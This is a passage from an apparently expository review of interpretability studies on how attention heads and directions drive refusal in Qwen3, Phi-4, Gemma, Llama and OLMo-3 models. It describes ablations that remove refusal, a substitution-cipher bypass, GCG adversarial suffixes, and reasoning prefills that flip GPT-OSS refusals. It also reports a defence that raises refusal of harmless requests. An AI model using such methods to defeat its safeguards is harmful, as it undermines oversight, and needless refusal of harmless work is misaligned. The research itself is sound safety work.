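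Scoring errors alone probably don't explain the single-head result in Llama-2, because the altered model did well on ordinary tasks and a different ablation had only a small effect under the same scoring method. But these errors make the exact rates hard to compare between studies. A fairer comparison would replace one head's output with its output on a harmless request, using the model's own template, and record both the change in the refusal score and a judgement of the full answer. Running that test on Llama-2 and a newer model would also show whether the effect depends on how recent the model is.

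## Qwen3-8B: a head that triggers refusal but writes little of it

Replacing a head's output with what it produces on a harmless counterpart of the same prompt is a fairer test than flattening its attention. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) applied this test to Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 36 layers of 32 heads each. One head in the middle layers influenced the model's response, although it wrote almost nothing towards refusal itself. Its effect was small, and most of the evidence comes from internal scores rather than refusals in generated answers.

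### Political questions in matched pairs

Frank studied political censorship in the Qwen experiments, using 120 pairs of questions on 15 topics that are politically sensitive in China. For example, one pair has a question about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and another about what happened at the Berlin Wall that year. For Phi-4-mini, from Microsoft, and Gemma-2-2B, from Google, Frank studied refusal by pairing harmful requests with benign ones of similar structure.

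Automated judges counted only 9 refusals in Qwen3-8B's answers to 120 political questions, eight of them on the eight Tiananmen questions. The other answers were mostly factual, evasive or slanted towards the Chinese government's position. The judges probably undercounted, since two people who read the answers from another run marked 22 and 44 of the 120 as refusals. Even so, most of the pairs test how the model handles a sensitive topic, and refusal is only one possible outcome. Frank calls the step from recognising a topic to choosing a kind of response "routing".

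### Four measurements

Frank used four measurements, each of which answers a different question about a head.

| Measurement | What Frank changes | What Frank measures | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Nothing | Each head's write towards refusal tokens | Which heads write the refusal signal directly |
| Directional intervention | One direction inside a head | Probability of the control answer | Whether that direction in the head matters |
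| Swap | The head's activation, exchanged within a pair | Probability of the control answer | Whether the head carries what differs between the prompts |
| Knockout | The early head's output, set to zero | Later heads' writes towards refusal tokens | Whether later heads depend on the early one |

For attribution, Frank projected each head's write at the last prompt position onto a difference of output tokens:

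$$d_i = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} W_U[r] \;-\; W_U[a_i]$$

Here R is a fixed set of refusal tokens, and a_i is the first meaningful token of the model's answer to the control question in pair i. Frank subtracted the head's projection on the control question from its projection on the sensitive one, which cancels any push towards refusal that is the same on both questions. The largest differences came from heads in layers 28 to 35. Head 17.17 (head 17 of layer 17) ranked 292nd of 1,152. It stayed between 277th and 314th under four related definitions of the token difference, so its low rank doesn't depend on the exact choice of tokens.

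The directional intervention starts from a detection direction, which separates sensitive from control prompts in the residual stream. For each head, Frank found the direction q in the head's own activation z that best reproduces the detection direction once the head writes it out, and then changed the activation to

$$z' = z - 5\,(z \cdot q)\,q$$

The intervention is more drastic than an ablation, because a factor of 5 reverses the component along q and makes it four times as large, whereas a factor of 1 would remove it.

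To measure its effect on a whole answer, Frank had the model write a short answer to the control question, placed the same answer after the sensitive question, and computed its average negative log-probability per token, ℓ. A fall in ℓ means the control answer has become more probable. Head 22.7 had the largest effect, lowering ℓ by 0.137 nats per token, which makes each token about 15% more likely on average. Head 17.17 ranked sixth in a first pass over 24 pairs.

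Frank then swapped the activations of the ten heads that had scored highest on this intervention. With s for the sensitive prompt, c for the control prompt and h ← c for a head that receives its activation from the control prompt, the two scores are

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}$$

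where Frank averaged the numerators and denominators over all pairs before dividing. Head 17.17 had the highest combined score of the ten, with a necessity of 1.13% and a sufficiency of 0.34%. Suppose the control answer costs 3 nats more per token after the sensitive question than after its own. Swapping this head would then recover about 0.03 of those 3 nats.

The effect is unlikely to be chance. Frank randomly flipped the signs of the pairs' results 10,000 times, and the combined score never reached the observed one, even using the best of the ten heads each time. But this shows only that the effect is reliably above zero. Frank did not swap the other 1,142 heads, and some of them might have larger effects.

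The score also mixes the model's refusal policy with the question's subject. A head that only copied the word "Tiananmen" forward would make an answer about the Berlin Wall less likely, so it could pass both tests without affecting whether the model refuses. Frank matched the controls for structure and seriousness, but the questions are about different events, so their subjects still differ.

To test whether later heads depend on head 17.17, Frank set its output to zero and repeated the attribution for six heads in layers 22 and 23. Five of them then wrote 5% to 26% less towards refusal. The sixth, head 22.6, shifted towards refusal and offset about 30% of the others' combined loss, much as the backup heads in GPT-2 small did. In a check on 20 pairs, knocking out head 17.17 reduced the later heads' writing towards refusal by an average of 10.5%, compared with 3.9% for ten random heads at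 similar depths and 7.7% for the most disruptive of those ten.

The pattern was weaker in the other two models. After Frank knocked out head 13.7 in Phi-4-mini, three of five later heads wrote less towards refusal, one showed no clear change, and one wrote more. After Frank knocked out head 13.2 in Gemma-2-2B, two of three later heads wrote less. The scores of two Gemma heads before layer 13, which cannot depend on head 13.2, also changed slightly, probably because removing a head alters the final normalisation.

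### Gate heads and amplifier heads

Frank calls head 17.17 a gate and the later heads that depend on it amplifiers. In the swap test, a gate is both necessary and sufficient, whereas an amplifier is necessary but largely insufficient. The names also fit where the heads attend. Head 17.17 attends mainly to the sensitive words on sensitive questions and to ordinary punctuation on the controls. The amplifiers in layers 22 and 23 attend to formatting and position tokens on both, so they seem to get their information from what earlier components wrote at those tokens rather than from the request itself.

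This would explain why attribution and the causal tests give different results. If head 17.17 writes a signal that later heads convert into refusal, attribution assigns the effect to the later heads. Attribution similarly understated the effect of the head that guides the correct letter heads in Chinchilla 70B.

The evidence for this sequence is incomplete. In the swap, Frank replaced the head's activation at every position the two prompts share, so the result doesn't show whether the write that matters is at the last position or at an earlier template token. The knockout shows that removing the gate weakens the amplifiers, but the effect could pass through MLP layers or other heads. Path patching from the gate to the amplifiers' inputs would separate the direct effect from these indirect ones.

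Frank also scored swaps by how much they changed the final stream's projection onto a detection direction. The average size of the effect was about 2 for head 17.17 and between 5.2 and 8.7 for the most important MLP layers, so head 17.17 isn't the only important component.

### Whether the model stops refusing

In an early screen, Phi-4-mini refused all 30 harmful requests both before and after Frank ablated the gate, which suggests that the gate does not control refusal alone. Intervening on 26 heads together reduced refusals to 18 of 30.

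Frank later had two people score answers from a larger test, in which Phi-4-mini responded to 120 harmful requests under six conditions. The raters judged 33 answers per condition without knowing which condition each came from. They agreed on 194 of the 198 answers, and a third rater settled the other four.

| Heads altered in Phi-4-mini | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| Gate, head 13.7 | 32 of 33 |
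| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 of 33 |
| Top ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
| Earlier group of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

Altering the gate had no clear effect. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 8, so a modest effect is possible but a large one is unlikely. Altering ten heads across several layers had a far larger effect than altering seven in one layer. Altering the group of 26 heads had less effect than altering the ten, perhaps because the 26, which Frank describes as a mixed group, included heads that push against refusal. The ten were chosen for pushing towards refusal.

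This is the best evidence in the study that attention heads control refusal in generated answers, and it suggests that a group of heads spread over several layers is responsible. But none of the six conditions altered ten random heads, so the test can't rule out that some of the drop in refusals came from general disruption. The raters also judged only whether an answer was a refusal, not whether it was harmful or coherent.

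In Gemma-2-2B, intervening on all the selected heads left 29 of 30 refusals in place. The gate in that model affects later heads but barely changes the model's behaviour. In Phi-4-mini, the change in the residual stream's projection onto a harmful-minus-harmless direction didn't predict which answers stopped being refusals within a given condition.

The gate looks more important when the usual harm signal is missing. Frank encoded harmful requests with a substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another, and taught the model the cipher in the prompt. Phi-4-mini then tried to decode the text and refused none of the 120 requests. When Frank inserted the gate's activation from the unencoded request only at the last prompt position, an automated check counted 58 refusals. This suggests that one head's write at that position can be enough to cause refusal, even though the model doesn't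 need the head on ordinary requests. This could happen if ordinary requests trigger refusal through several routes and the cipher blocks them all.

No human checked those 58 refusals, and the result did not replicate in Qwen3-8B, where inserting the activations of up to ten heads produced no refusals. However, the same automated check had found only 9 refusals among the 120 unencoded questions, so there was little refusal to restore.

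### Larger models

Frank ran the first three measurements on nine more models, for a total of twelve, ranging from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Comparing four pairs of models, each pair from the same family, shows what changes with size. In the table, the intervention effect is the largest fall in ℓ from applying the directional intervention to a single head. Necessity and depth are given for the head with the highest combined score in the swap test, which is often not the head with the largest intervention effect.

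| Family | Parameters | Intervention effect (nats per token) | Necessity | Depth in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2B → 9B | 1.015 → 0.129 | 8.4% → 1.9% | 50% → 90% |
| Qwen3 | 8B → 32B | 0.137 → 0.105 | 1.1% → 3.2% | 47% → 88% |
| Phi-4 | 3.8B → 14B | 1.422 → 0.083 | 3.4% → 2.6% | 33% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B → 72B | 0.906 → 0.016 | 2.4% → 1.3% | 89% → 99% |

The intervention effect was smaller in the larger model of every pair, and in Qwen2.5 it shrank more than fiftyfold. Necessity fell in three pairs but rose in Qwen3. This is consistent with larger models spreading the decision over more heads, although effect sizes vary widely between small models.

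In an earlier abstract for *How Alignment Routes*, Frank wrote that swapping detects the same gate-and-amplifier pattern in all twelve models and is "the only reliable audit" at scale. The results don't support a claim that strong, and Frank now presents the tests on the other nine models only as screens for candidate heads. The selection rule picks the head with the highest sum of necessity and sufficiency, even if one of them is negative. In Llama-3.3-70B, the selected head had slightly negative sufficiency, so it doesn't meet Frank's definition of a gate.

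A bigger problem is that the selected head in Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B is in the last layer. No attention head comes after it, so it can't be a gate that triggers later amplifiers. These heads may well carry information about the prompt, but their role must differ from that of head 17.17.

Which heads are selected also depends on the data and the model version. The candidate in Llama-3.2-3B moved from layer 13 to layer 27 when Frank went from 16 pairs to 120. Across generations of Qwen, at most two of the top 20 heads stayed the same, so a developer who monitors particular heads would have to find them again after each release.

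### Detection heads and refusal heads

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, also divide the work into stages, but they look for groups of heads and select each group by a different criterion. Their detection heads are the ones whose attention moves to a harmful word. They wrote 51 pairs of prompts that differ by a minimal change, such as "bomb" and "model" in a request for instructions. The detection score for head h is the extra attention that it pays from the last prompt token to the changed positions T:

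$$D_h = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left(A_h(x_{\text{harm}})_{n,t} - A_h(x_{\text{neutral}})_{n,t}\right)\right]$$

where n is the last prompt position. Their refusal heads are the ones that write most strongly along a refusal direction while the model generates its answer. A third group, safety neurons, consists of MLP neurons that write along the same direction.

The two groups of heads also differ at the last prompt position. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the detection heads wrote an average of 0.065 along the refusal direction on harmful prompts and 0.020 on neutral ones, while the refusal heads wrote 0.235 and 0.148. The refusal heads write more, but they write much of it whether or not the prompt is harmful, whereas most of the detection heads' small contribution appears only on harmful prompts. Chu and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-4B, except that the refusal heads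 also clearly distinguished harmful prompts from neutral ones.

To test whether the detection heads affect the refusal heads, Chu and colleagues swapped the detection heads' output within a pair and measured how much of the gap in the refusal heads' writes this explained. As a defence, they then edited the model's weights to double the output of the top 3% of detection heads and refusal heads and, in some models, to multiply the output of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5. The table gives both results. The attack, GCG, uses an optimised adversarial suffix, and they optimised new suffixes against each edited model. The last column covers harmless requests that look dangerous.

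| Model | Gap closed by neutral output in harmful run | Gap closed by harmful output in neutral run | Safe answers under attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7% | 18.2% | 77% → 98% | 38.8% → 45.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 30.3% | 65.5% | 53% → 87% | 69.4% → 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 70.6% | 36% → 62% | 31.6% → 48.3% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1% | 39.4% | 10% → 18% | 19.7% → 26.2% |
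| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 51.5% | 30% → 70% | 18.8% → 28.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.5% | 59.8% | 53% → 89% | 26.1% → 35.9% |

In five of the six models, the detection heads have a substantial effect on the refusal heads. The percentages for this effect are far larger than the 1.13% for Frank's gate, but the two aren't comparable, because Chu and colleagues swapped a whole group of heads (at 3%, this would be about 31 in Llama-2-7b-chat) and measured the effect on other heads, whereas Frank swapped one head and measured the effect on a whole answer. In all six models, inserting the harmful output closed more of the gap than removing it did. This suggests that the refusal heads also receive the signal by other routes, which still work when the detection heads' harmful output is removed.

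Llama-3-8B doesn't fit the account well. Removing the harm information from its detection heads barely changed what the refusal heads wrote, yet doubling only the detection heads' output raised the share of safe answers under a GCG attack from 72% to 97%. So either the detection heads influence refusal mainly by some other path, or doubling their output has an effect that their normal output lacks.

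The defence also increased refusals of harmless requests by 6 to 17 percentage points in every model except Llama-2, which already refused most of them. Scores on standard benchmarks mostly fell by less than 4 points. Stronger scaling can destroy the protection. Llama-3-8B gave safe answers to 99% of the attacks when the top 3% of both kinds of head were doubled and the neurons left unchanged, but to only 8% when the same heads were multiplied by four. The heads evidently work only within a limited range, so increasing their output doesn't always produce more refusal.

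### Added refusal vectors act through what heads copy

Detection heads and gate heads matter because of where they attend. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found that attention weights matter much less when a researcher adds a refusal direction to the residual stream. They added the direction to make Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B refuse harmless requests, and subtracted it to make them answer harmful ones.

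The researchers ran each model with and without steering at every step of the answer to separate where heads attend from what they copy. In one test, the steered run used the attention weights from the unsteered run. In another, it used the unsteered values, which are the vectors that the heads copy. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B and the average loss of steering performance across all three models.

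| Change to the steered run | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Average loss, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 83% | |
| Attention weights frozen | 93% | 70% | 8.8% |
| Values frozen | 51% | 33% | 64.0% |
| Vector's direct effect on the values removed | 81% | 37% | 47.0% |
| Vector's direct effect on the MLPs removed | 38% | 50% | 45.2% |

Steering still worked well with frozen attention weights, but it lost most of its effect with frozen values. Much of that loss comes from the added vector itself passing through the heads. Ignoring normalisation, if the same vector s is added at every position with strength α, a head's output becomes

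$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}(x_j + \alpha s) \;=\; \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j \;+\; \alpha\, W_{OV}\, s$$

because the attention weights sum to one. The last term is the same wherever the head attends. Cheng and colleagues call it the head's steering value vector, up to scaling, and they translated it into words by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. For one head in Gemma 2 2B, the top words included "prohibition" and "forbidding", even with a steering vector that gave no meaningful words itself. The output-value matrices of some heads can therefore turn a general push towards refusal into something closer to the words of a refusal.

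Cheng and colleagues treated each link from one component's output to another's input as a separate connection. In Qwen3-8B, about 8% of the connections after the steering layer were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect. Of the 1,500 most important connections, 24% led to values and only 6% to the queries and keys that determine attention. In the two smaller models, steering vectors learned by different methods used largely the same connections, although the vectors were not very similar.

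These results are compatible with Frank's gate and with the finding that "refuse and redirect" acts through queries in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Steering adds the same vector at every token, so a head receives it wherever it attends. In an ordinary request, the harm is in particular words, and a head has to attend to those words to pick it up. In Qwen3-8B, Cheng and colleagues also added their vector at layer 20, three layers after head 17.17, so it could affect the amplifiers in layers 22 and 23 but not where the gate attends.

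## OLMo-3: which heads write the refusal decision and what they read

Frank's tests in Qwen3-8B followed one head and the later heads that depend on it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, a September 2026 preprint by Orion Reblitz-Richardson, measures how much each head in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct writes towards refusal. It then tests which information about a request changes the refusal signal, or, in the paper's terms, what refusal "reads". OLMo-3 is a chat model from the research institute Ai2, which also publishes checkpoints from the model's training.

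Reblitz-Richardson is the paper's only author, and its central causal result comes only from OLMo-3. The paper also reports fewer or weaker tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-OSS-20B (an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI).

### A position with few active dimensions

Most of the measurements come from what the paper calls the decision token, a part of the chat template near the end of the prompt. The paper describes it both as the last position before the model replies and as the token before the assistant header. In most templates these are different tokens, so some results may concern a position slightly before the last one.

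Reblitz-Richardson estimates how many dimensions the residual stream uses there with the participation ratio. Activations from many prompts vary along a set of perpendicular axes. If λ_i is the variance along axis i (an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix), the ratio is

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes the ratio as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the same spectrum. With a variance of 1 on each of four axes, the ratio is 4²/4 = 4. With variances of 7, 1, 1 and 1, it is 10²/52, or about 1.9, because most of the variation lies along one axis.

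The table compares the decision token with tokens in the text of the request. Standardising means dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation first.

| Model | Decision token | Decision token, standardised | Last content token | Average over content tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 62.8 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 13.5 | 42.4 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | 14.2 | 97.3 | 26.7 |
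| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.4 | 12.8 | | |

The paper's headline figures are 14.7, 8.6, 10.2 and 12.8. Only the 12.8, for GPT-OSS, is standardised, and the GPT-OSS figure comparable with the other three is 9.4.

These ratios are very low for a residual stream with thousands of coordinates, and the small sample (240 texts, or 128 for GPT-OSS) doesn't explain them. Reblitz-Richardson shuffled each coordinate's values across the texts, which keeps each coordinate's variance but removes the correlations between coordinates. The shuffled data had ratios 12 to 24 times as high.

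The comparison with content tokens is less informative because the decision token is the same on every prompt, while the content tokens differ, and that alone adds variance in many directions. Another template token would be a fairer comparison. A low ratio also doesn't show that refusal uses one of the few high-variance dimensions. In OLMo-3, the refusal direction ranks in the lowest tenth by variance, so it may contribute very little to the ratio.

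### Why projection tests are unreliable there

Projecting the refusal direction onto a moral subspace can help look for a link between refusal and moral content. Reblitz-Richardson built such a subspace from three directions, each the difference in means between morally loaded and neutral texts from one dataset. The datasets contain everyday stories, fables and short descriptions of right or wrong conduct. A unit vector lies mostly inside the subspace if its projection onto it has a length near 1.

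Even an unrelated direction has some projection. In a space with d equally active dimensions, a random direction's projection onto a k-dimensional subspace has a typical length of

$$\sqrt{k/d}$$

For three of OLMo-3's 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.03, so a projection of 0.2 would stand out. For three out of 14.7 dimensions, it is 0.45. For random directions drawn with the actual covariance at the decision token, the 95th percentile was 0.557.

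Reblitz-Richardson checked the test on a case with a known answer by projecting each moral direction onto the span of the other two. The results at the decision token were only 0.40 to 0.47, below the threshold for random directions. The test doesn't detect moral content there even when it is present, so a low score for refusal is not evidence of whether refusal depends on such content.

The paper treats 0.45, 0.557 and a similar threshold for cosines as three independent estimates of the position's dimension, all about 15. A companion paper on method, *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), withdraws that reading and uses them only to check that the numbers are the right size. One is a typical value and another is a 95th percentile, so they don't estimate the same quantity.

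Reblitz-Richardson compared two directions from the decision token, the refusal direction and a "judgement" direction, which is the difference between activations before the model approves of something and before it disapproves. Their cosine was 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama and 0.32 in Qwen, all below the random thresholds of 0.41 to 0.51. These results show no detectable alignment, and they leave open whether one decision affects the other. Reblitz-Richardson's interpretation of the OLMo-3 and Llama results as active separation of the two decisions goes too far, because with 15 equally active dimensions, two unrelated directions have a cosine between −0.10 and 0.10 more than a quarter of the time.

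### A correction for OLMo-3's normalisation

Adding up the heads' writes takes an extra step in OLMo-3. Most current models normalise the input to each attention or MLP block and add the block's raw output to the residual stream. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes the previous generation of OLMo, gives a different arrangement that OLMo-3 shares:

$$h = x + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{Attention}(x)), \qquad h_{\text{out}} = h + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{MLP}(h))$$

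OLMo-3 applies normalisation after the block, so a head's raw output isn't what enters the residual stream. When Reblitz-Richardson ignored this and added up the raw contributions along the refusal direction, the total was 3.05 times the true write. The error initially went unnoticed because the automatic check only required a total of at least 0.90, so it could catch missing contributions but not inflated ones.

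The correction applies the same rescaling to each head that the model applies to the whole block. If u is the block's raw output, γ its learned scaling factors and a_h the raw output of head h, then

$$g = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\mathrm{mean}(u^2) + \varepsilon}}, \qquad \text{write}_h = g \odot a_h$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and ⊙ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate. Suppose the root mean square of u is 6 and every factor in γ is 2. Each head's write is then a third of its raw output.

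With this correction, the contributions added up to 0.9999 of the true write, and the MLP layers' share rose from 23% to 38%. Llama-3.1 normalises its inputs instead, and its contributions added up to 1.0008 without correction.

The corrected accounting is exact for this prompt, but it doesn't predict the effect of ablating a head. The divisor depends on all the heads in a layer, so removing one would rescale the writes of the others.

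### One leading head and many smaller ones

Reblitz-Richardson ranks heads by specificity, which adjusts each head's write along the refusal direction against a baseline matched to the decision token. Head 16.23 (layer 16, head 23) ranks first, with 11.7% of the total. The top ten heads supply 45%, and the top 67 supply 80%. Those 67 are about an eighth of the 544 heads in layers 0 through 16, which have 32 heads each. The MLP layers supply 38% of the whole write, and studies of other models disagree about how large that share usually is.

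The table lists the ten leading heads. The last column gives the cosine between what each head reads from earlier tokens and the harmfulness direction.

| Head | Write towards refusal | Attention to instruction tokens | Attention to content tokens | Cosine with harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.23 | 0.742 | 74% | 27% | 0.26 |
| 15.2 | 0.302 | 30% | 68% | 0.23 |
| 14.19 | 0.334 | 78% | 22% | 0.25 |
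| 15.0 | 0.265 | 64% | 31% | 0.25 |
| 11.20 | 0.246 | 88% | 13% | 0.19 |
| 16.21 | 0.172 | 74% | 26% | 0.23 |
| 14.22 | 0.178 | 44% | 56% | 0.26 |
| 15.6 | 0.175 | 4% | 64% | 0.03 |
| 13.29 | 0.139 | 0% | 2% | 0.03 |
| 15.15 | −0.130 | 10% | 51% | 0.09 |

Head 15.15 writes against refusal, but the published values add up to 45% only if you count its contribution as positive. The ranking therefore seems to sum the absolute sizes of the writes. Two heads that cancel each other out would both increase that total, so the net push towards refusal could come from fewer than 67 heads.

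The ranking also measures only what each head writes directly, and the paper doesn't test it by removing the heads. A head that acts through later heads, like the gate in Qwen3-8B, would rank low here even if the decision depended heavily on it.

Siu and colleagues describe refusal in four other models as sparse, but their results still allow for many heads contributing, so they are compatible with this long list of heads. Removing the refusal direction from only the outputs of selected components had 88% to 101% of the effect of removing it from the residual stream. The selected components were 28% to 48% of those below the layer where they intervened. But they count whole attention layers, so their sparse set for Qwen3-4B contains every head in four layers. In that model, removing the direction from only the unselected components still produced a harmful compliance rate of 34.6%.

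### What the leading heads attend to

Five of the ten leading heads attend mainly to what the paper calls instruction tokens, and four attend mainly to other content tokens. Elsewhere, Reblitz-Richardson uses "instruction token" for the position at the end of the request where Zhao and colleagues measured harmfulness. If the label means the same here, these five heads take their information mainly from the position where harmfulness was easiest to read in Zhao and colleagues' models.

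Head 13.29 attends almost entirely to the template. It could belong to the two-step route through the template that Leong and colleagues' patching suggested.

None of the ten heads simply copies harm. No head's cosine with the harmfulness direction exceeds 0.26, and the paper labels all ten as neither moral nor harm heads. Together, they could still deliver a strong harm signal. For example, if ten vectors of equal length each have a cosine of 0.25 with the harmfulness direction, and their remaining components are orthogonal to one another, their sum has a cosine of 0.63 with that direction, because the shared components add up faster than the orthogonal ones.

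### Swapping part of what differs between two requests

Attention patterns show where a head takes information from, but not which information matters. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson used pairs of similar requests with opposite moral status. One illustrative pair asks for help either with embezzling from an employer or with handling the employer's money honestly. The test, called a rank sweep, works as follows:

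1. Replace the activations from one request with those from its twin, and measure how far the decision token moves along the refusal direction and along the judgement direction.
2. Find the main directions in which morally loaded texts differ from matched neutral ones, and order them by variance.
3. Repeat the replacement, but transfer only the part of the difference that lies in the first k of these directions.
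4. Divide the resulting movement by the movement from the full replacement.

In symbols, with P_k as the projection onto the first k directions and r as either refusal or judgement,

$$x' = x + P_k\,(x_{\text{twin}} - x), \qquad R_r(k) = \frac{\Delta_r(k)}{\Delta_r(\text{full})}$$

A value of 0.25 means that these k directions carry a quarter of the effect.

| Moral directions transferred | Refusal, all 42 pairs (95% interval) | Refusal, first 23 pairs | Refusal, 19 new pairs | Moral judgement |
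|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.66 |

Adding more directions to the moral subspace stops changing refusal after about three, but keeps changing judgement. Random directions had almost no effect on refusal. Transferring only the harmfulness direction moved refusal by 0.33 of the full effect, slightly more than all 16 moral directions did. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm and only a little on the wider moral content that the model uses for judgement.

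The levelling off is fairly convincing because it appears in both groups of pairs. The gap between refusal and judgement is less certain. The paper gives no interval for the gap at each number of directions, but it gives one for a closely related gap, the difference in how much of the full effect each measure keeps when the transfer is restricted to the original three-direction subspace. With 42 pairs, that difference is 0.21, and its interval of −0.07 to 0.39 includes zero. The paper estimates that settling the matter would take about 140 pairs. The 19 new pairs also tested only refusal, because the judgement figures come from a separate set of pairs that stayed the same.

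Even if the gap is real, the harmfulness direction accounts for only a third of the effect on refusal. Some of the other two thirds may also come from harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differ between categories, so one average direction would miss part of it. The rest could come from differences in topic or wording, which no pair of requests can remove completely.

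The sweep measures movement inside the model, and it isn't clear how much of that movement would show up as refusals. On a set of requests graded by how bad the user's intent was, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of requests even at the worst level.

The first moral direction alone captures 97% of the average difference between moral and neutral texts, yet transferring it has almost no effect on refusal or even on moral judgement (top row of the table). A difference in means can therefore separate two kinds of text very well and still have little influence on what the model does. Most work on refusal starts from a difference in means, and this result is a good reason to follow it with an intervention.

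### Other models and other depths

Reblitz-Richardson ran similar replacements in Llama and Qwen. The depth of the replacement mattered a great deal, as the two rows for OLMo-3 show.

| Model | Layer | Refusal | Moral judgement | Refusal, harmfulness direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
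| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 | 0.54 | about 0.66 | 0.38 |

In Llama, the moral directions account for most of the effect on refusal and the harmfulness direction alone accounts for much less, so refusal there seems to draw on broad moral content. Qwen falls in between. Its gap of 0.12 between refusal and judgement comes from only 19 pairs and has an interval from −0.04 to 0.25, so the paper calls the result indeterminate.

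OLMo-3's gap shrinks from 0.42 at layer 16 to 0.10 at layer 12. The paper still classes the gap as open at layer 12, although 0.10 is about the size of Qwen's unresolved gap. The contrast with Llama at the same layer rests more on the share of the refusal effect that the moral directions carry, which is 0.43 in OLMo-3 and 0.85 in Llama.

The models also differ in when the decision becomes hard to change. For Llama, Reblitz-Richardson wrote 36 pairs of requests that the model refuses about half the time. At layer 16, adding harmful content moved the refusal signal by 0.142, but removing it moved the signal by only −0.014, which is indistinguishable from zero. A simple statistic summarises the imbalance:

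$$A = \frac{|\text{add}| - |\text{remove}|}{|\text{add}| + |\text{remove}|} = \frac{0.142 - 0.014}{0.142 + 0.014} \approx 0.82$$

Removing harmful content weakened Llama's refusal signal at layers 8, 12 and 14. At layer 12, A is −0.28, and its interval includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson therefore attributes the 0.82 to measuring too late, after the decision to refuse was already fixed, rather than to a one-way refusal peculiar to Llama. In OLMo-3 and Qwen, removing harmful content still had a clear effect at the layer where the paper measures the decision, so their decisions seem to be fixed later.

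GPT-OSS reasons before it answers, and this reasoning can reverse its decision. Reblitz-Richardson wrote the start of the reasoning for it. With an argument that a harmless request was dangerous, the model refused in 7 of 7 cases. With an argument that a harmful request was acceptable, it complied in 6 of 10 cases, and in 5 of 10 when the test was repeated. An earlier version of the second test used weaker arguments and produced no reversals in 7 attempts.

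The projection onto GPT-OSS's refusal direction also fell as the arguments became stronger, but the projections onto about one in five random directions changed as much. So the evidence for reversibility is the model's behaviour on these few requests. The evidence about what its refusal depends on is weaker still. It is only correlational, because the paper reports no replacement test for GPT-OSS. During reasoning, the model's refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with harmfulness and 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace.

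Reblitz-Richardson suggests that models may reverse a refusal more easily when their refusal depends on less information. This hypothesis is based on three models that also differ in size, training and architecture.

### Two ablations that disagree

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* also reports two attempts to remove the refusal direction from OLMo-3, with opposite results. One edits the weights that produce the attention and MLP outputs in layer 19. The other edits the residual stream itself after layer 16, at every position, while the model writes its answer:

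$$W' = (I - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top})\,W \;\;\text{(weights)}, \qquad x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r \;\;\text{(residual stream)}$$

The weight edit lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 57.5% to 0%. The residual-stream edit raised it from 62% to 78%. Of 100 requests, 33 changed from compliance to refusal and 17 changed the other way, and the answers remained coherent. Removing any of five random directions changed no decisions, so general disruption doesn't explain the effect.

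Editing the weights limits what layer 19 adds but leaves everything that earlier layers wrote. Editing the stream removes what has accumulated along the refusal direction by layer 16, but later layers can write along it again. After the weight edit, OLMo-3's normalisation also rescales each coordinate of the edited matrix's output, which can restore a component along the refusal direction and changes the size of the other components.

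Erasing the direction from the stream also sets every request's projection to zero, which might explain why some decisions changed to refusal and others to compliance. Suppose the requests that OLMo-3 refuses have a projection of 1 and those it answers have a projection of −1. Setting both to zero weakens the push towards refusal in the first group and removes a push towards compliance in the second. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and the two experiments also used different layers and slightly different scoring procedures.

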